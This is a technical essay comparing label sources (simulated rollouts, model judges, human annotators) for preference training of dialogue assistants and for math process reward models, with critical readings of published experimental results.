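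Two other limitations matter for close branches. First, a clean label still records which reply is better but not by how much, so a perfect correction would make the model treat a ten-point advantage as certain. Second, Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the ordinary weight, or 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%, so the weight never reaches zero. If a model can memorise individual pairs, this loss pushes it towards a wrong label even harder than DPO does, because the correction depends on many similar pairs averaging out.

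### More rollouts or more pairs

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also estimated that robust DPO with noisy labels needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. For the flight pair with eight rollouts, that factor is about 6.4.

Including the rollouts wasted on ties, replacing one clean label takes about 46 rollouts per branch if the program runs one for each pair, 63 if it runs eight, and 149 if it runs 122. By this measure, spreading rollouts over many pairs is much more efficient than making each label reliable.

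The calculation assumes that the flip rate is known, that the pairs resemble one another, and that new prefixes and replies cost nothing. It fails for rare types of conversation, where there may not be 46 similar pairs to collect and it makes sense to run more rollouts for the few available. It also doesn't help when a developer needs to check an individual label, for example to measure a judge's accuracy.

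### Regression on the score difference

A different approach keeps the size of each result and does not choose a winner at all. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced REFUEL, a method that trains the model to predict the difference between two branches' final scores. It runs one rollout from each of two replies to a shared prefix and minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

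Here $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the current training round, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two finished conversations, and $\eta$ controls how far those scores can move the model. The square brackets contain the same kind of log-ratio difference that DPO uses.

One rollout per branch is enough because squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average result. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. For the flight pair, B minus A is then +1 in 28% of comparisons, 0 in 54% and −1 in 18%. The average is 0.10, the true margin. Ties count as evidence that the difference is small, and the method requires no threshold or assumed flip rate. More data makes the estimate more precise without changing its target, whereas DPO's target changes with the number of rollouts.

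Like DPO, REFUEL needs many comparisons. A single comparison gives −1, 0 or +1, never a value like 0.10, so a model that memorises each pair will learn noise. Unlike DPO, REFUEL also needs scores on a meaningful scale. If a model judge supplies them, a two-point difference should mean about the same in every conversation. Regression doesn't correct bias in the user simulator.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues tested REFUEL in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user and a reward model scoring the whole conversation. They trained Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 compared its conversations with those of the original model. The most relevant comparison is between two simpler methods that both started rollouts from the same kind of existing prefixes. One used the scores to label replies as chosen or rejected for DPO, and the other used them for regression. Over the five turns, DPO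 had an average win rate of 52.7%, and regression had 54.2%. At the fifth turn, their win rates were 49.2% and 54.6%. Full REFUEL, which also generates its prefixes with the current model, averaged 56.3% after one round and 56.6% after two.

The test used 500 prompts, so an average difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, and the larger gap at the fifth turn is only one of five comparisons. REFUEL used new prefixes as well as regression, so its further gain may not come from regression alone. These results are consistent with the argument for keeping the margin, but the argument is more convincing than this evidence.

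### When repeated verdicts agree

When two branches are close, their rollout results overlap, and the program can use that overlap to estimate how often its labels are flipped. A turn-only judge doesn't allow this. If the judge's bias towards complete answers makes it pick the wrong reply every time, a soft label based on its votes would put nearly all the probability on that reply, and a loss designed for random flips would correct almost nothing.

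A judge's stated margin is no more reliable. It measures how different the two replies look to that judge, so filtering by a minimum margin would keep the flight pair and might discard a pair in which two similar-looking replies lead to very different outcomes. Asking a second judge is more informative than asking the same judge again, as the two reward models in Deng and colleagues' study show, but the second judge should be substantially different. In the same study, DPO margins from two models of the same family, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were strongly correlated, so their agreement would add little evidence.

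The judge may still be as accurate as simulation on close pairs. With eight rollouts per branch and ties broken by a coin flip, simulation orders the flight pair correctly 66% of the time. A judge that was right on two thirds of such pairs would match that with one query per pair. However, the simulation's random errors partly cancel over many similar pairs, while a judge that always prefers the complete answer will be wrong on every pair like this one and right on others. Bias in the user simulator doesn't cancel either, even when the rollouts agree closely.

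## Do outcome labels train better dialogue models?

A direct test of which label source is better would keep the prefixes and replies fixed, label them both ways, train a model on each version, and compare how well the models serve real users. Counting wrong labels isn't enough, because random and consistent errors affect training differently. Published experiments have done parts of this test, usually with simulated users instead of real ones.

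### The same questions with different labels

The cleanest comparison is a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. They used short factual queries that people had typed into Google, many of them ambiguous. For example, a query that mentions "football" could be about either of two sports. They fine-tuned a model to write clarifying questions, had it write six for each query, and formed preference pairs from the six. They labelled the pairs in three ways and trained a separate copy of the model with DPO on each set of labels.

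The turn-only labels came from Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The other two versions simulated one user for each correct answer that annotators had recorded, and each user expected a different answer. The user replied to the clarifying question, and another model then answered the original query. The "match" labels ranked the clarifying questions by the share of simulated users who got the answer they expected. The "likelihood" labels ranked them by the probability that the answering model assigned to the expected answers, whether or not it would have given them.

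GPT-4 simulated the users in a test of 1,960 queries. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model gives answers that nobody expected or misses answers that somebody expected.

| Labels used for DPO | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model, no simulation | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Simulation, likelihood | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
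| Simulation, match | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained on the match labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on the reward model's labels. Llama 3 did slightly worse when trained on the reward model's labels than with no preference training. Every candidate was a clarifying question and every model in the table always asked one, so the match labels improved scores by making the questions more useful, not more frequent.

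How a program scores a conversation's ending can matter as much as whether it simulates one. The likelihood labels were also based on what followed each question, yet with Llama 2 they did worse than the reward model.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the reward model. The match labels used the list of correct answers, which the reward model did not have, and they rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. A stronger baseline would be a judge that had the same list and predicted which question would separate the answers. The experiment is good evidence that labels tied to the target work better than a general-purpose reward model, but weaker evidence that getting such labels requires simulating the conversation.

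The match labels also beat the reward model's by more on queries with a single correct answer (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0 points), even though clarification should matter less when the query is clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even to a clear query. Another possible reason is that the simulated user knows the answer. The researchers rejected replies that contained it, but a reply can strongly hint at the answer without naming it. If asked which actor in a film they mean, a simulated user who expects a particular name might reply "the British one", while a real user who doesn't know the name couldn't. Questions that draw out hints would then score better in both the labelling and the test.

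The results also depend on which model gives the final answer. In the main experiment, this was a separate model trained for the purpose. Merging the two models into one that both asked and answered lowered the score from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma. The merged Llama 2 model scored barely above the 28.3 of the reward-model version, which still had the separate answering model.

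### Learning when to ask

The flight pair is a choice between asking a question and giving an answer. Zhang and colleagues studied that choice in a second experiment. They added a direct answer to the six candidate questions and ranked all seven replies with the match method, breaking ties in favor of the direct answer.

DPO on these labels made all three models ask clarifying questions more often, even with a tie rule that discourages questions. The share of queries on which the model asked one rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. F1 rose by 3.0, 0.9 and 4.3 points, respectively.

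The models did not become very good at choosing when to ask. With Llama 2, the trained model scored 24.3, while a version that asked about the same proportion of queries, chosen at random, scored 23.4. The trained model was noticeably better than random at identifying when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%), but hardly better at identifying which queries people had marked as ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%). A separate classifier trained to predict when asking would help reached 59.0% on that measure, although its overall F1 was slightly lower.

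One would expect this pattern from outcome labels because they favour a question only when the answering model can use the reply. If the model would get an ambiguous query wrong even after clarification, the labels don't train it to ask. The tie rule adds to the effect because, when a question and a direct answer both fail for every simulated user, they tie at zero and the wrong answer becomes the chosen reply. With F1 scores in the twenties, such ties were probably common. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance would need to discard the ties or add a third kind of reply.

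Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version of this second model on turn-only labels, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would have taught it to ask less. A newer experiment builds the cost of asking into the reward. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained assistants to correct false health claims in conversation. At each turn, the assistant either asks the user another question or gives its final correction. The reward for correcting is the quality of the correction now. The reward for asking is the expected quality of the correction at the end of the conversation, minus a cost that grows with the number of questions already asked. The assistant should therefore ask when

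$$R_{\text{future}}(h_t)-R(h_t)>c\,n_t$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $R$ is the quality score, $n_t$ is the number of questions asked and $c$ is the cost per question. With an invented cost of 0.02, an assistant that has asked three questions should ask again only if it expects the correction to improve by more than 0.06.

GPT-4o-mini simulated users who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they believed the claim, and a Mistral model judged quality. Song and colleagues scored both actions at the same point in a conversation, so their study compares branches, although they trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

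Song and colleagues argue that rewarding only the next turn would miss the later benefit of asking a question. Their quality score measures how well a correction suits the user, how clear its evidence is and whether it offers practical steps, but a question contains no correction to score.

Always asking a fixed series of questions worked nearly as well as training with this forward-looking reward. On the dataset that Song and colleagues used for training, a Llama model trained with the reward scored 0.71 on utility (quality minus a penalty for asking). A model that always asked the fixed series scored 0.70, and one that asked nothing scored 0.56, so almost all of the gain came from asking questions at all. Learning when to ask mainly shortened conversations, from 5 turns to an average of 3.56.

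The forward-looking reward may also have overvalued questions. In the training data, Song and colleagues scored each question by the best continuation that followed it, which overstates its value for the same reason that the best of several replies with noisy scores looks better than it is. The reward also ignored factual accuracy, and simulating further ahead can't protect a quality that the final score leaves out. On one of the three test sets, the rate of factual errors fell from 0.13 with fixed questions to 0.08 with the trained Llama model, but rose from 0.01 to 0.14 with a small Gemma 4 model.

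Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, the system they trained with rollouts, on a task outside its training data. They gave questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous, to the version trained on coding conversations. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the Llama model it started from. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, where none was needed, up from 9.6%. Training raised the difference between the two rates from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model did learn to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones.

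### How far ahead to look

Another way to test outcome labels is to keep the scoring method fixed and vary how many further exchanges are simulated, where zero means judging only the next turn. Wu and colleagues did this on one task, in which a user and an assistant write a document together and a program compares the result with a target article. They trained models with six rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply, using a model judge's rating of its helpfulness, its word overlap with the target, or that overlap combined with scores for efficiency and engagement. The other three used the combined score after simulating one, two or three further exchanges.

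The look-ahead rewards produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engaging assistants than the immediate rewards, and results generally improved with depth. Wu and colleagues chose a depth of two as a compromise between results and computation. The most useful comparison is between the combined score at depth zero and the same score with look-ahead, because only the simulation changes. But at depth zero, a clarifying question has almost no overlap with the target article, so that score represents a judge with no foresight. The helpfulness judge is closer to how developers label turns in practice, and it also did worse than look-ahead.

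The differences on this task were probably modest. In the main results, the word-overlap score was 32.2 for the untrained model and 36.4 for the model trained with DPO on look-ahead labels. Prompting the untrained model to ask questions and anticipate the user's needs raised its score to 35.0, two thirds of the gain from training. With training, the engagement score rose much more, from 46 to 82, but a large increase was to be expected because the training reward included a model judge's rating of engagement.

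The two sources can lead to different results, as in their coding example, where a helpfulness judge preferred immediate code but a question ranked higher in the rollouts. After the immediate code, the simulated user corrected the assistant's assumptions, but the final program still failed its tests. The conversation that began with the question used fewer tokens and ended with a program that passed all of them. This is one chosen example, so it can't show how often the two sources disagree or how often the rollouts are right when they do. The two full conversations also came from different models, so the better ending may be partly due to a better assistant.

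Baruch and colleagues trained their counselling model for seven rounds at depth zero and seven at depth five. After each round, the model held 96 conversations with simulated patients. GPT-3.5 scored these on two questionnaires, one about satisfaction with the session and one about the working alliance (the relationship between therapist and patient).

| Average final score | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
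|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 3.45 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| Depth 5 | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 3.79 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.98 |

Baruch and colleagues compared the best models from each depth, which scored 3.78 and 3.98. The difference was significant for the working alliance (p = 0.03), but not for satisfaction (p = 0.21) or overall (p = 0.08).

Choosing the best round probably understates the difference. The seven depth-zero scores have a standard deviation of 0.07, close to the standard error of an average over 96 such conversations, which is about 0.08. The depth-zero model therefore shows no sign of improving after the first round, and its peak in round four may well be luck. The depth-five scores mostly kept rising. Averaged over all seven rounds, the scores are 3.65 at depth zero and 3.85 at depth five. By the last round the gap is 0.42,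 more than four standard errors if we treat the conversations as independent.

This makes it unlikely that the difference between the final two models comes from the sample of test conversations, but it could still come from the training runs. Each depth had only one run, and each round built on the one before, so a lucky start could have affected all seven. The runs also differed in more than their labels. Each session continued from the highest-scoring reply, so the two runs soon had different prefixes, and the rule that discarded pairs with a margin below 0.1 could have removed a different number of pairs from each.

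A larger concern is that GPT-3.5 played the patient and scored the sessions in both training and testing. The only significant result was on the questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether the therapist "let me know when it was happy or sad". Look-ahead may have taught the model to score higher with this evaluator without making it a better counsellor. The program also simulated only one path per reply, so many labels on close pairs were probably wrong. Baruch and colleagues leave the question of whether look-ahead helps, and why, to future work.

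*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on training assistants for emotional support, found that simulating two steps ahead worked best. Shorter simulations could miss delayed effects on the user, and longer ones added noise from later replies.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the average scores of two branches differ by 6 points after one simulated step and by 10 after two or more. If every step adds the same amount of independent random variation to the score, the noise grows with the square root of the depth. The ratio of difference to noise is then proportional to 6 at depth one, 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 at depth two and 10/√3 ≈ 5.8 at depth three. Labels are therefore most reliable at depth two, however many rollouts the program averages. The best depth would be greater for the flight pair, where the benefit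 of asking appears only after three exchanges, so no single depth is likely to suit every task.

### When a judge does as well

In a 2024 experiment, Shani and colleagues found that conversation-level feedback worked better than turn-level feedback, but in another of their comparisons a judge did as well as simulation. They trained a small language model to play a teacher explaining a topic to a student, played by another small model. The student preferred a particular style of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher had to discover it. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, provided the preference labels for training.

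Gemini compared two complete lessons on the same topic for the conversation-level methods, while the training data for the turn-level methods contained two alternative replies at each of the teacher's turns. In tests with a separate judge, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on conversation-level feedback won about 60% of comparisons against teachers trained with turn-level methods. The best of the researchers' new algorithms, which also used conversation-level feedback, won about 69%. With a larger, 3-billion-parameter teacher and Gemini as the judge, the conversation-level teacher won 82% of comparisons against one trained on turn-only labels.

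These results support training on outcomes in general, but they don't test outcome labels for branches. The two lessons in a conversation-level comparison share only the topic and can differ from the first message, so the preference doesn't show which turn made one lesson better. To work that out, the algorithm generates new lessons as the teacher improves and trains a second network to estimate how well a lesson is going at each point. The turn-level methods do neither, so the 60% reflects a different training method as well as different feedback. Gao, Zhan and colleagues' tests of REFUEL have a similar complication, because the single-turn baselines trained only on the last turn of a conversation while the multi-turn methods trained on every turn.

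The comparison between the turn-level methods does test branch labels. Shani and colleagues labelled the pairs of replies in two ways. In one, Gemini read the lesson so far and both replies, then picked one reply. In the other, a program continued the lesson from each reply, and Gemini compared the finished lessons. The researchers then trained teachers on each set of labels with the same two algorithms.

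The results were almost equal. With standard reinforcement learning from preferences, the teacher trained on the judge's labels won 51.5% of comparisons against the one trained on simulated outcomes, and with the second algorithm it won 51.0%. The standard deviations across training runs were 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points, so neither result differs clearly from 50%. Against the untrained teacher, the judge's labels did slightly better with the first algorithm (an 83.6% win rate to 80.3%), and the simulated outcomes did slightly better with the second (67.6% to 65.3%).

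The prompt told Gemini, the judge, to assume that the lesson would continue and to choose the reply that "will lead to a better interaction", so it was forecasting outcomes rather than grading the replies as they stood. Its forecasts may have been as good as the simulations because Gemini is a strong model, while the simulated teacher and student were small models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Gemini may have predicted how a lesson would develop better than they could simulate it.

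The task also suited the judge. The instructions define a good lesson as one where the teacher explains clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions, and where the student feels comfortable asking them. A judge can see much of this in a single reply. In most pairs, the reply with higher immediate quality probably also had higher later value, so simulation had little to correct. Flight booking is much harder for a judge because the better reply achieves nothing by itself.

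Shani and colleagues suggest that both kinds of turn-level label did worse because the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to estimate, and because any estimate becomes outdated as the teacher changes. But feedback on whole conversations isn't always better than simulation from individual turns. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* found that, with the same number of simulated turns, rollouts from each turn trained a better model than a method that scores complete conversations and gives every turn the same credit. The findings are compatible because Shani and colleagues' conversation-level methods estimated each turn's contribution, whereas the conversation-level method in the later comparison did not.

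### What people noticed

Of these experiments, only CollabLLM's had people use the trained model. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or CollabLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant, rated the interaction every three turns, and rated the document at the end.

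CollabLLM did best on every measure, but not by much. On ten-point scales, its average rating was higher than the better alternative's by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 points for the interaction. With about 67 people per assistant, and assuming that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of such a difference is 0.17, so chance could easily explain either one. The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which matches the gap in the share of users who gave their document a score of at least 9 (56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the original model). People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model, saving about two minutes.

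How the ratings changed during a conversation may be more informative. People's ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while their ratings of CollabLLM rose. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users praised it for raising things they hadn't thought of, although one said it asked for information they had already given. A patient simulated user may not penalise that mistake enough for training to remove it.

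The study doesn't show that outcome labels caused the improvement, because CollabLLM had extra training on this kind of task and the first alternative didn't. In a blog post for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues describe that alternative as a baseline "trained with single-turn rewards", but in the paper it is Llama-3.1-8B with no further training. The study didn't include a model trained for as long as CollabLLM on a judge's turn-only labels, which might have impressed people just as much.

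### Small models and willing users

Most of the trained models in these experiments have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Shani and colleagues' are smaller. It is hard to say whether simulated outcomes or a judge would provide better labels for training a larger model. A stronger assistant makes better use of a user's answer, so good questions become more valuable and a judge that overlooks them does more harm. But a stronger judge also predicts that value better. The near-tie in the teaching experiment came from pairing a strong judge with weak simulated speakers, and the reward model that lost in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was a general-purpose one with 7 billion parameters.

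Simulated users are a more serious limitation, because studies often use the same one for training and testing. GPT-4o-mini played the users throughout CollabLLM's automatic tests and in Song and colleagues' experiments, and GPT-3.5 played them for Baruch and colleagues. If the simulated user patiently answers every question, outcome labels will favour asking questions, and asking them will also improve the test results. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by testing with a different simulator, but both of their simulators had access to the expected answer.

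The choice of simulator also affects how much a model learns to ask. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trained a model to ask questions while solving mathematical problems. Replacing a Llama simulator with GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 32.7% to 34.0% and made the model ask more. The reward had a larger effect. Rewarding helpfulness alone gave higher accuracy but the most questions, which the paper describes as a tendency to over-ask. In the CollabLLM coding example, a helpfulness judge favoured asking less, so a reward called "helpfulness" can train a model to ask more or less depending on what it measures.

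The tasks also favour asking questions. Document writing starts from a vague request, the health conversations go better after almost any question, and Zhang and colleagues' models scored higher in testing when they always asked a question. None of the experiments compares label sources on a broad sample of ordinary requests. In most pairs from such a sample, both answers might be reasonable, and a judge could do just as well with much less computation.

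*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. Seven language models asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases. The researchers then trained a model to ask questions, using as its reward the sum of the information a question obtains immediately and its estimated value for the rest of the conversation. The trained model drew out missing information on over 88% of vague queries and didn't ask too many questions when a query was complete.

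This result supports looking ahead, but the main comparisons were with prompting, a search method and ordinary fine-tuning, not with a judge's labels. The estimates of later value may also have been too high. The program made them by following paths through a graph of possible conversations it had built before training. A stronger model had written the questions in that graph after seeing the information the user was withholding. Each estimate therefore depended on the assistant asking excellent questions from then on, which the model in training couldn't yet do. The test queries also made the decision easier than it often is in practice, because the researchers created the vague ones by removing details from unusually complete requests, and many real requests fall somewhere in between.

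## What did a three-way comparison on mathematics show?

None of these dialogue experiments labelled the same replies by simulation, by a judge and by people, and then trained a model on each version. The closest comparison comes from mathematics, where a program can continue a partly written solution many times and check each final answer without a simulated user. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A step corresponds roughly to an assistant turn, and the problem and earlier steps correspond to the prefix.

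### Labelling and testing

For the rollout labels, a Qwen2.5-Math model completed each solution eight times from every step. The researchers marked a step correct if at least one completion reached the known answer. This rule is lenient. If the model recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, that step still has a 90% chance of being marked correct ($1-0.75^8$).

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as a judge, labelled the same 860,000 samples. It checked each paragraph of a solution in order and stopped at the first error. Unlike a turn-only judge, it read the whole solution, including later steps. But it was instructed to assess whether each paragraph was logically and mathematically valid, not whether it would lead to the right answer.

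The human labels came from PRM800K, an existing dataset, and covered about 264,000 samples. They were for different solutions from the ones that rollouts and the judge labelled, and all the problems came from one benchmark. So only the comparison between rollouts and the judge keeps everything but the labels fixed.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels and tested each resulting reward model in two ways. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error finding with 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The reward model has to find that step or recognise that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that accepts or rejects everything scores zero. To test answer picking, another model wrote eight solutions to each problem,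 and the reward model chose the one whose step scores had the highest product. The score is the percentage of chosen solutions with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Error finding, average F1 | Error finding, GSM8K (easiest) | Error finding, Omni-MATH (hardest) | Best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
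| People | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The human labels produced the best error finder with less than a third as much data. The judge's labels beat the rollout labels on average, but not on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, the model trained on rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of the flawless solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because the model that completes the solutions often fails on hard problems even after a correct step, so the rollouts mark that step as wrong.

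Rollout labels don't always err in this direction. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on Math-Shepherd, an older set of rollout labels. That model accepted 95.0% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones.

### Why the order reversed

The three sources ranked in the opposite order on picking the best of eight answers, but the differences were very small. Choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three models. About two thirds of the rollouts' lead over each of the other sources comes from Minerva Math, a benchmark with 272 problems. The model trained on rollouts picked the right answer to eight more of those problems than the model trained on the judge's labels, and 13 more than the one trained on human labels. The model trained on Math-Shepherd averaged 64.3% across the seven benchmarks, below the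 model trained on human labels.

The reversal also doesn't appear consistently elsewhere. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, trained reward models on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and used them to choose among 64 solutions. The reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels did 5 percentage points better than the Math-Shepherd one on solutions from one model, 1.2 points worse on those from another, and equally well on those from a third.

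Zhang, Zheng and colleagues treat the reversal as real and attribute it to what the test rewards. Language models often reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found such a step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH ones. A reward model that detects the error gives the solution a low score and may pick one with a wrong answer instead, so a model that misses the error is more likely to pick the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels located the wrong step 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd.

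Several published reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score strongly affects the product of the step scores, so these models were mostly scoring the answer.

Multiplying the scores also makes less sense for a model trained on rollouts. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the product estimates the probability that they all are. A rollout score already takes the rest of the solution into account. If three steps in a row each leave a 60% chance of success, the product is 22%, although the chance of success is still 60%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report that using only the last step's score worked better for models trained on rollouts and worse for the others. But in their detailed results, three published models trained on rollouts did slightly worse with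 the last score than with the product.

### Correctness and outcome value

A step is correct if it follows validly from what came before, no matter who continues the solution. Its outcome value is the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer from that step. Rollouts estimate outcome value, but the error-finding test measures correctness.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a model trained on rollout labels that scored a wrong step high and a correct step low. The model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 equals 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3. Labels from seven completing models agreed with human step labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest model's labels were no better than the smallest's.

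Measures of correctness and value each add information, though the two are related. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says they "could be orthogonal", which seems too strong because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success. Wu, Song and colleagues multiplied the scores of a model trained on human labels and one trained on rollout labels. On ProcessBench, the first model had an F1 of 57.5 and the second had 25.3. The product of their scores reached 63.0, and a single model trained to predict both kinds of label reached 65.5.

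Part of that gain may come from a stricter threshold. Wu, Song and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its score was below 0.5, and multiplying two probabilities lowers every score. Choosing the best of 64 solutions doesn't involve a threshold, and on that task the product beat the better of the two separate models by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

Dialogue preference pairs usually compare replies by outcome value. In the flight pair, calling reply B's question correct or incorrect makes little sense. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, make the same argument about agents that use websites. An agent that clicks the wrong button can go back. An agent posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, a necessary step that takes it further from its goal. They therefore score an action by the expected chance of success after it and by how much it changes that chance.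 Both measures rank two replies to the same prefix the same way, because the chance of success before the reply is the same.

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that the best way to assess a tutor's reply is by its effect on the student's later behaviour and learning. They consider rollouts more robust than a judge, but rollouts with students required too many resources. They therefore used a judge to label tutoring dialogues, and they acknowledge that this made the labels noisier.

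Some replies contain claims that are right or wrong. Suppose the assistant moves the right flight to Friday but misstates the baggage allowance. An outcome label based only on the booking would not reflect the mistake, while a judge given the correct allowance can catch it. The mathematics results are a good reason to use a judge for errors of this kind.

Even in mathematics, people can't always agree on whether a step is correct. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three of up to five expert annotators agreed on the first error. They also didn't label the steps after the first error, since a step can follow validly from an earlier mistake.

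### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge both placed the first error at the same point. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. The filter reduced the amount of training data needed but not the labelling work, because every solution needed both labels.

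The benefit was clearer with more data. The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.5 million samples filtered from 3 million, reached an F1 of 73.5. The much larger judge scored 61.2 when used to find the errors directly. The rollouts therefore probably added information that the judge lacked, although the final model's training also differed in other ways.

Agreement is useful here because both methods estimate the same thing and often fail for different reasons. In the flight example, eight rollouts per branch pick the better reply about 70% of the time once ties are dropped. If a judge were right two thirds of the time and its errors were independent of the rollouts', the two would agree on 57% of pairs, and 82% of the labels they agreed on would be right.

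A judge with a consistent bias towards complete-looking answers would make the filter harmful. It would always pick reply A, so a pair would pass only when A also won the rollouts by luck, which happens 24.5% of the time. Every label that passed would be wrong. The filter would also remove the pairs that could teach the model when a question is worth asking. Using a judge that forecasts outcomes reasonably well would be safer.

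### Cleaning the rollout labels

Later work has made rollout labels much more accurate about correctness. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, began by measuring how often the completing model solves each problem from scratch. If the model rarely solves a problem, rollouts tend to place the first error too early, because the model fails even after correct steps. Rollouts from a capable model on an easy problem tend to place the error too late, because the model corrects mistakes in the earlier steps.

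They therefore used only problems that the model often solves. They accepted solutions with right answers without checking the steps, and ran eight completions per step only when the answer was wrong. For the steps just before the apparent error, they replaced the hard label with the model's success rate after that step divided by its success rate from scratch, capped at 1. If the model solves the problem 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a given step, that step gets 0.8.

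On ProcessBench, this reduced the share of noisy labels from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama model. Some of the improvement presumably comes from leaving out difficult problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model labelled 101,000 samples using 6% of the usual computation, and a reward model trained on them had an F1 of 56.8, about the same as that of the model trained on human labels. Training on nearly twice as much data raised the score to 59.1, but the model trained on human labels still scored higher on OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of the test (50.7 against 45.9).

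Ding and colleagues also improved consensus filtering by cleaning the rollouts. With about 100,000 samples and a 32-billion-parameter judge, F1 rose from 52.5 to 60.8. Their method still misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* deals with repaired mistakes more directly. A judge reads each successful completion and counts it as a failure for any step that a later step explicitly corrected. This raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then trained the reward model in several rounds, replacing labels that differed strongly from its predictions, and the F1 rose to 57.4. Accuracy on picking the best of eight answers also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. So a model can get better at finding errors without getting worse at picking answers.

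Replacing labels with the reward model's own predictions is riskier when most labels of one kind are wrong. If a user simulator consistently favours one kind of reply, the reward model will learn that preference and may then replace the few accurate labels with wrong ones.

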